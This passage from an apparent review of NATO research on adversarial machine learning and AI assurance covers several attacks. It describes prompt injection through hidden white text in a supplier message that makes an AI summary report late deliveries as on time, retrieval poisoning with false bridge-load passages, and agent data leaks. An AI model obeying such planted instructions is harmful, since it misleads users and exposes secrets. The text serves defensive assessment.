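which gives c = 0.8. The learner has to check four demonstrations out of five. If being caught cost the attacker 20, because an insider would go to prison, for example, checking half would be enough. A learner can thus save on checks by keeping a reliable record of who made each demonstration. The calculation assumes that the learner knows what the attacker stands to gain, which is doubtful for a foreign intelligence service, and that checks never miss anything, which is doubtful for a recording that goes wrong in five steps out of 100.

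Recordings of a defending team in a cyber exercise could be used as demonstrations to train an agent that defends networks. Anyone who took part in the exercise, or who handled the recordings before they reached the developer, could then influence the agent, so a nation that trains on a partner's recordings needs to know who those people were.

### From simulated games to fielded systems

If an agent loses a game to an opponent that uses only moves available to a real enemy, the weakness is probably real, and the developers have found it without suffering a real attack. A win is much weaker evidence that the agent is secure, because the game's designers decide which moves exist and may omit some that a real intruder could use. For example, few simulators let an intruder telephone the help desk and ask for a new password.

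Simulators of computer networks also simplify the moves they include. A simulated attack may take one step and succeed with a fixed probability, whereas an attack on a real network takes an unpredictable time, leaves traces in several logs and sometimes crashes the target. Emulation, which runs the real software on virtual computers, is far more realistic but slow. A million training steps would take about 17 minutes in a simulator that needs a thousandth of a second per step, and almost four months in an emulator that needs ten seconds. A sensible compromise is to train in the simulator and test in the emulator, and to treat any large difference between the two results as a fault in the simulator.

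Realistic conditions are easier to reproduce in cyber defence than in the other military uses of machine learning, because an emulator can run the same programs as the fielded network, with the same settings, whereas a simulated tank always differs from a real one. The attackers and the users who generate ordinary traffic are still artificial. Vehicles and their sensors have to be tested outdoors. The AI Strategic Challenge did this at Jervis Bay in New South Wales, where the Australian Department of Defence (2024) reported that more than 150 defence scientists from the five countries took part in live experiments. To show whether robustness learned in games carries over to live conditions, a trial would have to run the same agents in both settings, against opponents who are free to change their tactics between rounds.

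## AI assurance and generative AI at the specialist meetings

After a field trial, someone has to decide whether the results justify putting the system into service. An assurance case sets out the reasoning behind that decision so that other people can check it. The IST panel held a symposium on AI assurance, IST-210, in McLean, Virginia, in October 2025, and its task group IST-215 also works on the subject. Several other STO activities deal with generative AI, which includes large language models and other programs that produce text or images. Such programs are harder to cover in an assurance case because a language model may follow instructions contained in any document it processes.

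### An assurance case for a vehicle detector

An assurance case starts with a claim about a system in a stated use. An argument breaks that claim into smaller, testable claims, each of which needs its own evidence. The writer also records the doubts that the evidence does not resolve.

Suppose an air force wants a detector on a drone to choose which footage an analyst examines. It might claim that the detector is reliable enough for this on daylight flights below 1,000 metres over one supply road, against an enemy who has no copy of the model. The argument is that this claim holds if the four smaller claims below are true. All the numbers are invented.

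| Smaller claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The detector finds at least 90% of ordinary vehicles | It found 376 of 400 on trial flights | All the flights took place in summer |
| It finds at least 65% of vehicles painted to fool it | It found 48 of 60 painted vehicles | The testers used only three patterns |
| Nobody has tampered with the model | Records show where every training image came from, and the model file is the one the testers approved | A supplier may have kept false records |
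| The analyst rejects most false detections | Analysts rejected 54 of 60 errors that the testers planted | The analysts knew they were in a trial |

In the first row, the detector found 94% of the vehicles. The testers can be 95% confident that the true rate in the same conditions is above 91%, so the claim holds for summer. Separate flights are needed to test the claim in winter, or the air force can add "in summer" to the main claim.

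The evidence in the second row comes from the adversarial test, in which the testers flew 20 times against each of three painted patterns. The detector found the vehicle 19, 18 and 11 times. Its overall rate was 80%, and by the same calculation the true rate is above 69%. That looks good enough overall, but an enemy would choose the third pattern, against which the detector found only 55% of the vehicles. Some of that may be bad luck, because it is the worst of three small samples, so the testers should fly against that pattern again before they give up the claim.

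More flights would not remove the main doubt. If a detector finds 300 ordinary vehicles in a row, testers can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1%, provided that future vehicles resemble those in the test. Finding 300 painted vehicles would not justify the same conclusion, because an enemy will look for a different pattern that defeats the detector. The test can refute the second claim, but it can support it only for the patterns that somebody tried. It would be more honest to claim that the detector finds 65% of vehicles painted with any pattern that a named team could design in six weeks without access to the model, which is less reassuring but can be supported by a test.

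The main claim also depends on the enemy having no copy of the model. If a drone crashes behind enemy lines, the second row is out of date and the testers have to repeat its tests with white-box attacks. A well-written case lists such events in advance, along with who must stop using the detector when one occurs.

Doubts also add up across the rows, so a reviewer who is 95% sure of each of the four smaller claims may be only 80% sure that all four are true.

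Critics of assurance cases point out that the people who write them usually want the system approved, and that a neat table can look complete when a claim is missing. The table omits jamming of the drone's video link, for example. Having a separate team look for such gaps partly addresses these problems. An assurance case at least gives that team something to examine, unlike a list of test scores.

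### The IST-210 symposium

Researchers submitted 60 abstracts to the IST-210 symposium, "AI Security and Assurance for Military Systems". The organizers accepted 30 for a paper or a presentation, and 23 became full papers, each with at least two independent technical reviews. These figures come from CTC (2025), whose employee Dave Saranchak won the best paper award. CTC calls the symposium highly competitive despite the 50% acceptance rate.

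The NATO S&T Journal has invited expanded versions of selected papers for a special issue due in autumn 2026. It requires significant revision and suggests new experiments or deeper analysis, so results in the issue may differ from those presented in McLean. The journal's call for papers, *AISAMS26*, gives the best outline of the subject as the organizers see it. Adversarial AI and robustness make up one of its ten topics. Others cover assurance frameworks and metrics, certification, the security of AI systems that allies use together, and the risks of frontier and foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots. Attacks are one of several sources of doubt in this outline, much as in the table above.

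### The prize paper: what a captured model reveals

The winning paper concerns model inversion, an inference attack that tries to reconstruct a model's training images. A preprint with the same title and authors, *An Automated, Scalable Machine Learning Model Inversion Assessment Pipeline* (Shumaker, Carpenter and colleagues, 2025), presents a tool that measures how much a model reveals about its training data. Shumaker and colleagues also published a paper under this title at MILCOM, a military communications conference held in Los Angeles in the same month. The numbers below come from the preprint, and the symposium version may differ.

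The attack starts with a program that generates realistic images. It adjusts an image until the target model responds strongly to it as, say, a tank, and then repeats this for every class. Vision-language models, which connect pictures with text, then describe and label the results. People would find this work slow and often could not tell what a reconstructed image shows. The tool produces four scores, which the researchers call losses because they measure what the model's owner loses:

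- Quality loss is the share of reconstructed images that a separately trained model assigns to the right class.
- Feature loss is how often a program can infer the class from the written description of an image.
- Label loss is how often a vision-language model picks the right class from the images.
- Model stealing loss is the accuracy, on the owner's private training images, of a copy that the attacker has refined with the reconstructions.

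The composite score is the average of the four. The researchers call a model low risk if it scores below 55%, medium risk from 55% to 65%, and high risk above 65%. They ran most of their tests on STL-10, a public set of images in ten classes, and then tried the tool on pictures of military vehicles in five classes.

| Target model and images | Feature loss | Label loss | Composite score |
|---|---|---|---|
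| VGG16, STL-10 | 75.0% | 90.0% | 69.0% |
| MobileNetV2, STL-10 | 58.5% | 80.1% | 64.3% |
| ResNet50, STL-10 | 51.0% | 69.8% | 55.9% |
| VGG16, military vehicles, general tools | 14.6% | 25.8% | 40.9% |
| VGG16, military vehicles, tools adapted to them | 27.7% | 33.2% | 46.0% |

All three STL-10 models learned from the same data, so the 13-point difference in their composite scores came from architecture alone. A developer can use the score to choose between equally accurate models. Making 100 reconstructions per class revealed no more than making 10, so the test needs little computation.

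But the ranking depends on the weights. The researchers added feature loss and label loss themselves. Judging from the composite scores, the other two losses average about 56% for VGG16 and 59% for MobileNetV2. If those two older measures made up more than about 78% of the composite, MobileNetV2 would rank as the riskier model. A model's risk category can also change between experiments. ResNet50 was low risk in the first experiment but scored just above the low-risk cutoff in a later one, which used the same captioning program as the table.

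Both military results fall well inside the low-risk category. Shumaker and colleagues attribute this mainly to the target model, which classified only about 70% of its test images correctly, compared with 95% for the VGG16 model for STL-10. An armed force would want a more accurate model, which could leak more information. The vision-language models also struggled with the military images, and a label loss of 25.8% is barely better than the 20% expected from random guessing among five classes. An intelligence analyst who knows armoured vehicles might learn more from the same images.

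One of the four scores, quality loss, is also close to meaningless in this test. It reached 100% because the attack keeps only images that the target model already classifies correctly. The researchers acknowledge that such a score does not capture what an image really shows. Without quality loss, the composite for the general tools would fall from 40.9% to about 21%.

Model stealing loss would be more informative if it measured how much the attacker's copy gains or loses compared with the model the attacker started from. Here the attacker started from the separately trained model, which classified 69.8% of its test images correctly. After the researchers refined it with the reconstructions, its test accuracy was 24.9%, so a sensible attacker would have left the reconstructions out.

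For the last row of the table, the researchers adapted the image generator and the vision-language models by training them on the private images themselves, in order to find the highest risk. A real attacker who had those images would not need to reconstruct them. Part of the rise from 40.9% to 46.0% may therefore come from what the tools had already learned rather than from information leaked by the target model. A test with public pictures of similar vehicles would separate these two effects.

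In another experiment, the researchers attacked the STL-10 target by training an image generator for 12, 37 and 48 hours on two graphics processors. The longest run gave the highest values on all four measures. A hostile state can use far more computing time than this, so a low score from a short test is weak evidence that a model is secure, as with the weak evasion attacks discussed earlier.

In an assurance case, the tool would support a claim that a captured detector does not reveal what its owner has photographed. It is currently better suited to comparing versions of a model than to proving that a model is safe.

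### Meetings and groups on generative AI

IST-HFM-225, a research specialists' meeting of the information systems and human factors panels, covered generative AI in military applications. It took place in Wachtberg, Germany, and the STO published its proceedings in 2025. *Rethinking Trust* (2025), by Messier 42, a company that presented there, lists dangers including prompt injection, poisoned data from compromised sensors and the theft of a model's decision logic. The company proposed sorting protective measures into five areas: the model, the running system, the data, the supply chain and governance. These are one supplier's proposals, not recommendations of the meeting.

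Messier 42 also describes the risk that a language model can reveal a secret by combining harmless records, even with no attacker inside the system. Fuel orders, cancelled leave and extra catering may each be unclassified, but together they can show that a brigade is about to move. A system that checks whether the user is allowed to read each document will let the answer through, because the user is allowed to read them all. To prevent this, the system would have to check the answer as well as its sources, or limit how many records it can use to answer one question.

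At IST-209, a symposium in Oeiras, Portugal, in May 2025, researchers asked Microsoft Copilot about possible military uses of language models and then critically assessed its answers. They also studied which applications an armed force could build on commercial cloud services and concluded that the models' ability to summarize and generate text directly supports many of these applications. As with commercial malware detectors, the drawback is that an opponent may be able to practise on the same product.

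A second specialists' meeting on generative AI, IST-238, took place in Wachtberg from 24 to 26 March 2026. According to the Royal Military Academy's *NATO STO IST-238 Research Specialists' Meeting on "Military Applications of Generative AI"*, it was meant to share knowledge and to help start and coordinate research within the STO. Such meetings are more useful for finding subjects for task groups than for testing.

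The testing falls to task groups such as IST-207, on military applications of large language models, and SAS-SCI-207. Besides building its framework for comparing models, SAS-SCI-207 is to study one use in depth and recommend what nations need in order to work on AI together, according to the Royal Military Academy. The group runs from January 2025 to January 2028, so its final recommendations are not due before then.

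It matters a good deal whether its comparisons will cover attacks, because most tests of language models score how accurately a model follows instructions. A model that follows every instruction, including one an enemy has hidden in a report, could do very well on a test that contains only documents nobody has tampered with.

### Prompt injection

A language model receives its developer's rules, the user's request and any documents it has to process as one sequence of text. Nothing in that sequence reliably separates instructions from information. Prompt injection exploits this by placing an instruction in text that should contain only information.

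For example, a logistics officer asks an AI assistant to summarize 40 messages from suppliers. One message contains an instruction, in white letters on a white background, for any AI system that reads it to report all deliveries as on time. The summary looks normal, so the officer has no reason to open the message. This is a form of evasion attack, but the hidden instruction lets the attacker specify what the summary should say rather than just cause a mistake.

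Robust accuracy is hard to define for such an attack. With images, testers limit how much each pixel may change, whereas a planted instruction can have any length and wording. A filter can block known phrases, but the attacker can rephrase them, translate them or spread them over several messages.

Filters that stop most attempts still help less than their success rates suggest. If a filter and the model together resist 99% of attempts, and differently worded attempts fail independently, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and a 95% chance in 300. Assuming independence overstates the attacker's chances, because a defence that stops one wording often stops similar ones. But an attacker who can rehearse on the same commercial model will send only the wordings that worked.

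### Poisoned reference documents

Many organizations use retrieval-augmented generation, which connects a language model to a library of their own documents so that its answers are current and have sources. The system divides the documents into short passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts the user's question the same way, then gives the model the question along with the few passages whose numbers are closest to the question's.

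An attacker who can add documents to the library needs to add very few. Suppose a system searches a library of 50,000 passages and gives its model the five most similar to the question. An engineer asks what weight a certain bridge can carry, and the honest passages score at most 0.82 for similarity. The attacker has added three passages that repeat the likely wording of the question and give a false limit, and each scores above 0.85. Three of the five passages the model receives are therefore false, although the false passages make up only 0.006% of the library.

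The danger from false passages in a reference library depends far more on how highly the search ranks them than on their share of the library, although share is a reasonable first measure for poisoned examples in a training set. Testers can measure the danger directly by listing the most important questions, planting false passages, and counting how often these reach the model and how often they change the answer.

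Poisoned references take effect as soon as the system indexes them, whereas poisoned training data have no effect until somebody trains the model. The references are also easier to remove, because once someone finds the poisoned passages, deleting them restores the correct answers. Someone is much more likely to find them if the system logs the passages it used for each answer.

The system could also accept only one passage from each source. In the bridge example, an attacker with a single account could then get only one false passage accepted. The system could also rely only on documents that a known office has signed. That is probably enough for bridge limits but not for enemy positions, where this morning's patrol report may matter most.

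### Agents and the research outside NATO

A language-model agent can take actions such as searching a database, running a program or sending a message, so prompt injection can cause direct harm. The extent of the harm depends on what the agent is allowed to do. An agent that reads outside mail, has access to secret files and can send messages could leak those files on an outsider's instruction. Removing any one of these abilities prevents this kind of leak but makes the agent less useful.

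Several controls that Messier 42 recommends work this way. Isolating workloads and adjusting permissions to each task limit what a hijacked agent can reach. These controls don't protect the logistics officer from a false summary, because producing one requires no special permission.

Researchers outside the STO have been working on the same problems. SPIE's *Assurance and Security for AI-enabled Systems 2025* (2025), the proceedings of a conference in Orlando, includes a paper on threats to retrieval-augmented generation and one on measuring the adversarial risk of multimodal foundation models (which handle pictures as well as text) for military applications. Another paper tests whether an attacker can tell which documents were used to fine-tune a chat model; the McLean prize paper measured the equivalent for images. Nathaniel Bastian of West Point, who co-wrote the prize paper, was one of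 the three editors of the proceedings, so the two groups overlap.

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) deals with testing AI agents used in headquarters. It cites research on self-driving cars, test coverage for neural networks and the licensing of autonomous systems. Engineers of self-driving cars call the conditions in which a car is meant to drive itself, such as dry motorways by day, its operational design domain. This is close to the stated use in an assurance case. For an agent, the domain would have to include the documents it may read and the actions it may take, and both can change from one day to the next. An assurance case written last month may therefore no longer cover the agent, even if the model is unchanged.

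A test of an agent also needs to measure at least the share of attacks that succeed and the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completes. The first figure means little alone, because an agent that refuses every task is immune to injection. Developers can improve either figure by making the other worse.

### Human control as evidence

Armed forces often respond to doubts about a model by putting a person in charge of the decision, but the claim that this works also needs evidence. HFM-330, a task group of the human factors and medicine panel, proposed 17 methods for assuring human control. Its report examines how to balance human decisions with growing autonomy in military systems, according to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems*. Such methods could provide evidence for the fourth row of the detector's assurance case, where the analyst rejects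 false detections.

Good evidence for that row takes a lot of analyst time to gather. The analysts in the example rejected 90% of the planted errors, but one detection in ten was false, so they had reason to stay alert. If only one in 1,000 is false in service, they may get used to agreeing with the system. A trial at that rate would need 60,000 detections to include 60 planted errors. At ten seconds each, reviewing them would take about 167 hours, compared with 100 minutes for the original trial. Testers could instead add occasional false detections to normal work, as some airports do with images of weapons in baggage scanners, provided that the system withdraws them before anyone acts on them.

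Even perfect analysts could correct only some of the detector's errors. They can reject a lorry labelled as a tank because they see the footage, but they can't correct a miss because that footage never reaches them. Similarly, the logistics officer can't tell from a summary that it leaves out a late delivery. To find such errors, someone has to check a random sample of what the system discarded. If the detector discards 10,000 clips a day and 20 of them contain a vehicle, an analyst who checks 200 clips at random has about a one in three chance of seeing at least one of the 20.

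## What is published, what is restricted, and how long it takes

To check an assurance case, an outsider needs the test results behind it. If those results come from an STO group, the marking on the report determines who may read them. A report that isn't public may be secret, unfinished or awaiting publication.

### The markings and who may read what

NATO's *Directive on the Security of Information* (2012) bases the classification level on how much harm a leak would do. The table also includes the two markings below the classified levels.

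| Marking | Harm from a leak | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Public release | None expected | Anyone |
| NATO Unclassified | Too little to justify classification | People who need it for official work |
| NATO Restricted | Detrimental to NATO's interests or effectiveness | People with an official need and a briefing on the rules |
| NATO Confidential | Damage | People with an official need, a briefing and a security clearance |
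| NATO Secret | Grave damage | The same, with a higher clearance; registries record who receives it |

A further level, Cosmic Top Secret, is for information whose disclosure would do exceptionally grave damage. National rules can be stricter than NATO's. NATO requires a clearance only for Confidential and above, but *Návrhy nových aktivit Organizace pro vědu a technologie NATO*, the Czech list of proposed activities, says that Restricted information requires one too.

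The marking "NATO Unclassified" doesn't show whether a document is public. NATO's security directive has this marking and became public only because someone added a separate disclosure stamp. The review by Granak and colleagues is also marked "NATO UNCLASSIFIED", and anyone can read it online. Czech organizations have to request even unclassified NATO standards, according to *Ordering documents*, a page on a Czech army website.

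The originator, meaning the nation or NATO body that produced the information, sets its classification level, and nobody can change that level without the originator's consent. A reader who thinks a report is over-classified can only tell the originator. Authors who combine information from several sources must keep the original restrictions and check whether the combination deserves a higher level than its parts. For example, if five nations each describe an attack that worked on one of their detectors, a table listing all five detectors with the best attack on each could deserve a higher level than any of the five descriptions, because it would show an enemy which nation to attack and how.

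Public release requires separate approval. According to the NATO S&T Journal, contributors to the special issue on AI security and assurance must clear their papers with their own authorities or institutions. A paper with authors from several countries may need several clearances, and it can't be released until the last one arrives. If five authorities each independently have an 80% chance of answering within two months, the chance that all five do is about 33%.

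Without such an approval, unclassified papers of permanent value become public automatically only after 30 years, under the disclosure rules that NATO (2018) issued for its archives. An unclassified report from mid-2022 would come out on 1 January 2053, and a restricted one about a year later. Member nations review confidential and secret papers before release. If they withhold one, they may not review it again for ten years.

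Originators can propose earlier release, and the STO depends on this for its scientific work. The STO puts all its publicly releasable publications online. But NATO exempts details of current weapons systems and current information security from disclosure. These exemptions would cover a working attack on a missile's target recognition or a headquarters' malware detector for as long as the system stays in service.

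### Markings in the Czech list

The Czech list gives a marking for every activity proposed in autumn 2024. Leaving out one repeated entry, it has 119 activities.

| Activities | Public release | Unclassified | Restricted | Confidential | Secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All committees (119) | 14 | 89 | 3 | 0 | 13 |
| Led by the IST panel (11) | 1 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| AI or machine learning in the title (6) | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

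The IST panel's two secret activities are a meeting on protecting military communications from electronic attack and an exploratory team on how hostile states control information at home. Its only activity marked for public release is IST-224, the conference in Bath where the Fraunhofer researchers presented their camouflage patterns.

The last row shows at most that the STO did not plan to classify these six AI activities. It does not show that the STO does its AI research in the open, because none of the six is marked for public release and six is too small a sample. About 13% of all the activities on the list are classified, and if the same were true of AI activities, a group of six would still contain no classified ones 42% of the time.

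The markings also apply to the activities, not to the reports they produce. A task group marked unclassified could publish its main findings and put a working attack in a secret appendix. NATO encourages authors to divide documents this way so that the main text can circulate more widely. The complete document takes the marking of its most sensitive part.

The public list names secret activities, but only organizations with the right clearance can get further details. Readers cannot tell whether the STO omitted any activities whose titles were themselves too sensitive. IST-215 and IST-221 are not on the list because they were due to start before it came out, so it does not show how the STO marked them.

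Secret work on attacks against machine learning may also be outside the IST panel. The sensors panel and the systems concepts panel lead 30 of the 119 activities but 10 of the 16 classified ones. One of the 10 is SET-355, a secret task group on surveillance with new radar satellites. Research on attacking a real radar or missile seeker would fit these panels better than IST, and its title might not mention machine learning.

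### The gap in the abstracts

The STO's volume of abstracts for 2025 has eight entries from the IST panel but none from IST-210, IST-215 or IST-221. Their absence may have a simpler explanation than classification. The volume is described as a selection, so its editors may have left out some open reports. IST-215 and IST-221 were still within their three-year limit at the end of 2025 and may have had nothing to publish. IST-210 met in October, which left less than three months to prepare its papers for release that year.

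An earlier volume would have been better evidence, because NATO STO (2022) called its book of abstracts "the collection" of the technical reports published that year, which suggests it was complete. If a task group finished its report and a complete collection omitted it, that would at least raise the question of why. But even a complete collection would cover only published reports, so it would not show whether a missing report was secret or abandoned.

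The 2022 volume also shows that the STO publishes some weaknesses. One IST exploratory team examined hardware components that can be identified by tiny manufacturing differences, and reported in its abstract that current versions are vulnerable to machine-learning attacks. Here machine learning is the attacker's tool rather than the target. Another abstract, from SCI-224, describes simulations of flares and other countermeasures against anti-ship missiles. The nations ran a common scenario with generic data, which let them compare methods without building the scenario around a specific threat. A group on adversarial machine learning could do the same with a generic vehicle detector, although the results would only partly apply to detectors in service.

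The clearest public release on AI so far in 2026 is a report on human control by a task group of another panel, Human Factors and Medicine. The STO released it on 14 January, according to GovConExec. No final report from IST-215 or IST-221 is publicly known as of early October.

### How long publication takes

The most detailed timetable is for the IST-210 papers. The STO's 2024 programme, current as of 1 January that year, already listed the symposium, which took place 21 months later. Invited authors then had until 16 February 2026 to submit a longer manuscript, and reviewers had until 30 April to respond. Revised versions were due on 31 May and final ones on 26 June. If the issue appears in autumn 2026 as planned, it will come out 11 to 14 months after the symposium and almost three years after the programme listed the event.

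Much of the time after the symposium goes to ordinary academic work. Authors had about four months to write, and review and revision took another four. That schedule would be normal for a civilian journal, so military secrecy doesn't explain the whole delay. Clearance may add to it, but authors arrange clearance themselves and the timetable has no separate stage for it.

The task group IST-163, for example, took less than five years from starting work to publishing its final report. The Royal Military Academy dates the group's work from 2018 to 2022, and the report's abstract is in the 2022 volume, so the report came out less than a year after the work ended. The volume lists reports in order of publication, and this one is 28th out of 36, so it probably appeared in the second half of the year.

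| Activity | Work | Publication | Longest wait after the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| IST-163 | 2018 to 2022 | 2022 | Under a year |
| IST-210 | Symposium in October 2025 | Journal issue planned for autumn 2026 | About 14 months |
| IST-215 and IST-221 | Due to start in 2024 | Between early 2027 and late 2029, if they follow IST-163 | Unknown |

The last row assumes that each group works for three or four years and then takes up to a year to publish. This forecast is weak because it is based on only one earlier group. Still, if neither group has published anything by the end of 2029, the reports are more likely to have been classified or abandoned than to be unfinished.

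Groups sometimes publish a report before their work is complete, so the time to publication can understate the time to a result. IST-157, a task group on AI in command and control, planned to test a software tool at a NATO exercise in 2020, but the exercise was cancelled because of the pandemic. The group published its report in 2022 and moved the experiment to a new activity, IST-192.

Researchers can also publish elsewhere much sooner. The IST-210 prizewinners, for example, released a preprint and an open conference paper in 2025. This route is easiest for experiments on public data. A team that has tested a detector already in service would find it harder to get permission to publish, though its results would probably be more useful to other armed forces.

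### The argument over secrecy

A report on a successful attack can save an opponent months of work by showing which model is weak, what pattern to paint and from what distance the pattern fails. The opponent can use this immediately, while the defender has to retrain the model, test it again and install it on every drone. Even then, the attack may still work on an allied model that nobody has updated. Nations may also stop contributing results to a group if they expect the others to publish them.

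Much of the general knowledge about adversarial machine learning is already public. In March 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published *Adversarial Machine Learning: A Taxonomy and Terminology of Attacks and Mitigations*. Classifying a general description of evasion or poisoning would protect very little, because opponents can already read one. The case for secrecy is strongest when a military report adds evidence that a particular attack works on a particular system.

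Developers without a clearance cannot fix faults that are described only in secret reports. Many of these developers work for civilian suppliers or maintain free software that military systems use. MITRE quotes Tien Pham, who helped start the STO's exploratory teams on AI, as complaining that policymakers, developers and end users offer too little coherent guidance on safeguards. Secret reports do little to help, because most developers cannot take part in the discussion.

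Suppose a report describes an attack that an opponent has a 3% chance each month of finding independently, and developers need six months to fix the fault it exploits. Publishing the report immediately gives the opponent six months in which the attack certainly works. Telling the developers privately and publishing after the fix leaves a 17% chance that the opponent finds the attack before the fix. Keeping the report from the developers for two years raises that chance to 52% and leaves the fault unfixed.

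On these figures, it is best to tell the developers first, as security researchers often do with ordinary software faults. But this works less well when no complete fix exists. Adversarial training may stop one painted pattern and leave the detector open to the next, in which case the originator never reaches a safe date to publish. Telling the developers must also be legal. A supplier's engineers can receive a report marked Restricted after a briefing under NATO's rules, but they need clearances before they can receive one marked Confidential. Giving the part that explains the fix a lower marking could therefore matter more than publishing the whole report early.

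Unclassified results can also be restricted. The United States labels some of its information "controlled unclassified" and requires particular electronic protection for it. ALSSA, a US military centre that serves all the armed services, warns that this may have created a barrier to sharing with allies. An unclassified American test result could therefore fail to reach a Dutch or Norwegian colleague in the same STO group.

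Summaries are a possible compromise. The Joint Analysis and Lessons Learned Centre, another NATO body, keeps its full reports from the public but publishes factsheets on major exercises and other subjects, with the background, main findings and relevant recommendations. A factsheet on a vehicle detector could include a warning that painted patterns defeat models trained only on public photographs, without printing the patterns. An opponent would learn that the idea is worth trying but would still have to design a pattern, and a developer would know what to test.

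Withholding some results also makes the published ones less representative. Suppose STO teams run 40 tests and 20 find a serious weakness. If authorities release only 6 of those 20 results but 18 of the other 20, 25% of the published results show a serious weakness, compared with 50% of all the tests. Publishing the total number of tests, without details of the systems, would let readers see how many results were missing.

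## Whether the findings reach acquisition programmes

Published STO findings on attacks against machine learning affect equipment in service only when someone who sets a standard, writes a policy or signs a contract acts on them. STO scientists rarely have that authority. The findings can reach military equipment by four routes, which depend on different people and leave different evidence.

| Route | Who must act | What would show that it happened |
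|---|---|---|
| NATO standard | The Allies, a senior NATO committee and the NATO Standardization Office | A numbered STANAG or STANREC that draws on the group's work |
| NATO policy | Allied governments and the boards that work for them | A policy or certification rule containing something the group proposed |
| Purchase by a NATO agency | The command that needs the system and the agency that buys it | A tender, contract or acceptance test that uses the group's method |
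| National programme | A defence ministry or one of its programme offices | A national rule or contract that uses the method, or an account of who brought it there |

### What the STO aims for

Two strategies commit the STO to getting its results used. NATO's science and technology strategy encourages technical demonstrations to narrow the gap between research and delivering capabilities, according to NATO STO's programme for 2024. A second strategy, for the Collaborative Programme of Work from 2024 to 2030, aims for deliverables that have impact and that users exploit promptly, effectively and efficiently. This second strategy came out of a review the Science and Technology Board launched in September 2022, and the board approved the strategy in November 2023, according to NATO Science and Technology Organization's *2023 Highlights*.

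The STO's diagram of an activity's life cycle ends with the distribution of the publication or other deliverable, and includes no later stage for checking whether anybody used it. The Office of the Chief Scientist helps circulate results within NATO, and the committees provide a link to military users. But the team has usually broken up by then, so an officer who wants to put a robustness test into a contract in 2029 may find that its designers have moved on to other work.

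Some types of activity bring researchers closer to users, such as field trials and technical courses for military decision-makers. Another is the military application study, which quickly assesses whether a technology could fix an operational deficiency. It would suit a narrow question, such as whether painted patterns defeat one type of drone detector. The IST panel's known work on AI security consists of exploratory teams, task groups and meetings, and includes no military application study.

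### NATO standards

A standard can start with almost anyone. NATO Standardization Office's *Directive for the Production, Maintenance and Management of NATO Standardization Documents* (2022) sets out the procedure:

1. Any interested party, which could be an STO group, submits a proposal that covers the subject, the need, the effect on interoperability, a possible solution and the urgency.
2. Staff of the tasking authority, the senior committee responsible for the subject, ask the Allies whether the need is real and whether they have the capacity to develop a solution.
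3. If the Allies confirm both, the staff draft a standardization task and the authority approves it.
4. A working group selects an existing standard or writes a new one.
5. The Allies ratify a STANAG or approve a STANREC.
6. The director of the NATO Standardization Office promulgates the document, and nations put it to use.

A proposal based on excellent science can still fail at the second step, because the Allies also have to judge whether the work is worth their experts' time. Leaders at a summit, the North Atlantic Council or NATO's defence planning process can also direct a committee to produce a standard, and the committee cannot reject the task because the Allies have already endorsed it. A sentence on AI robustness in a defence planning document could therefore do more to bring about a standard than a finished STO report that has no sponsor.

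A STANAG covers standards that forces need in order to work together, while a STANREC is non-binding and covers useful equipment practices that do not affect interoperability. A method for testing a vehicle detector used by only one nation would fit a STANREC. If the detector passes its results to another nation's model, the second nation needs to know how reliable those results are under attack, so the method would belong in a STANAG. Even then, a nation can ratify a STANAG in part or with reservations, and someone in that nation still has to write the requirement into a contract.

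HFM-327 is a good example of how an STO group can aim directly at a standard. Its purpose was to write a STANREC that equipment buyers could use, without anyone else having to derive one from a technical report. The outcome is also easier to check than most, because the Standardization Office keeps a database of each document's history and status.

No AI security group is known to have a similar product. It is unclear from their titles whether IST-215 or IST-221 will produce a standard. SAS-SCI-207 comes closest, with its planned framework for assessing language software. But a framework in an STO report becomes a NATO standard only if somebody proposes it and the Allies take it through the remaining steps.

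STO research on other subjects has contributed to standards. The STO's maritime research centre has developed ways of using STANAG 4748, the NATO standard for digital underwater communication. According to the STO, the centre has also helped bring its software for dividing tasks among unmanned vessels into STANAG 4817. Some of this work took place at REPMUS, a Portuguese naval exercise, where the centre's infrastructure let more than 100 nodes from 30 institutions and 14 nations exchange messages in 2023.

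The maritime centre has its own staff and paying customers, so it can keep improving a standard for a decade, whereas a task group on adversarial attacks has three years. That is a serious disadvantage, because researchers keep publishing new attacks and a standard on them would need revision more often than one on underwater messages, where the physics of sound stays much the same. A task group that wanted a lasting standard would have to find a permanent body to maintain it.

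An STO contribution could also reach a standard without anyone noticing. NATO committees must use suitable civil standards wherever they can instead of writing their own. If the ISO/IEC series on the robustness of neural networks proves suitable, NATO's standard may be a short covering document that refers to it. The STO's knowledge of what an enemy can do to a radar or a camera would then fit best in a handbook, which the NATO Standardization Office allows as a supplement to a standard. Contractors could follow that handbook without knowing that its list of attacks came from the STO.

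### NATO policy

NATO's AI policy already calls for the kind of evidence that the STO groups study. The first AI strategy, from 2021, set out six principles of responsible use. One of them, reliability, makes a system's safety, security and robustness subject to testing within its intended use and throughout its life. The revised strategy of July 2024 added the aim of an alliance-wide arrangement for testing AI, including a network of test centres. Neither the principle nor the aim specifies which attacks testers should try or how strong to make them, and an STO group could supply those details.

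The Data and AI Review Board is the body best placed to use the groups' findings. Allied defence ministers created it in October 2022 to put NATO's principles for responsible AI use into practice, and in early 2023 it began work on a certification standard for responsible AI. If the board made certification depend on an attack test, suppliers would have a commercial reason to pass it. There is no established link between the board's work and any IST group.

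The connection to the AI strategy is somewhat better documented. MITRE's staff expected the findings of the 2023 exploratory teams to inform the strategy's update. The timing fits, since the revised strategy appeared about 16 months after the teams began work. But officials could have received a briefing without changing the text. Drafts from before and after the briefing would be better evidence, as would an official's account of which passages came from the teams.

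In the foreword to the review by Granak and colleagues, the Chief Scientist also addressed policymakers directly, hoping that the STO's research would guide NATO and its Allies as they brought AI into their strategic thinking and their forces. Such reviews are non-binding advice. *Advancing the NATO Special Operations Forces Lifecycle* (2022), published a month earlier in the same STO series, carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the official position of NATO or of individual governments.

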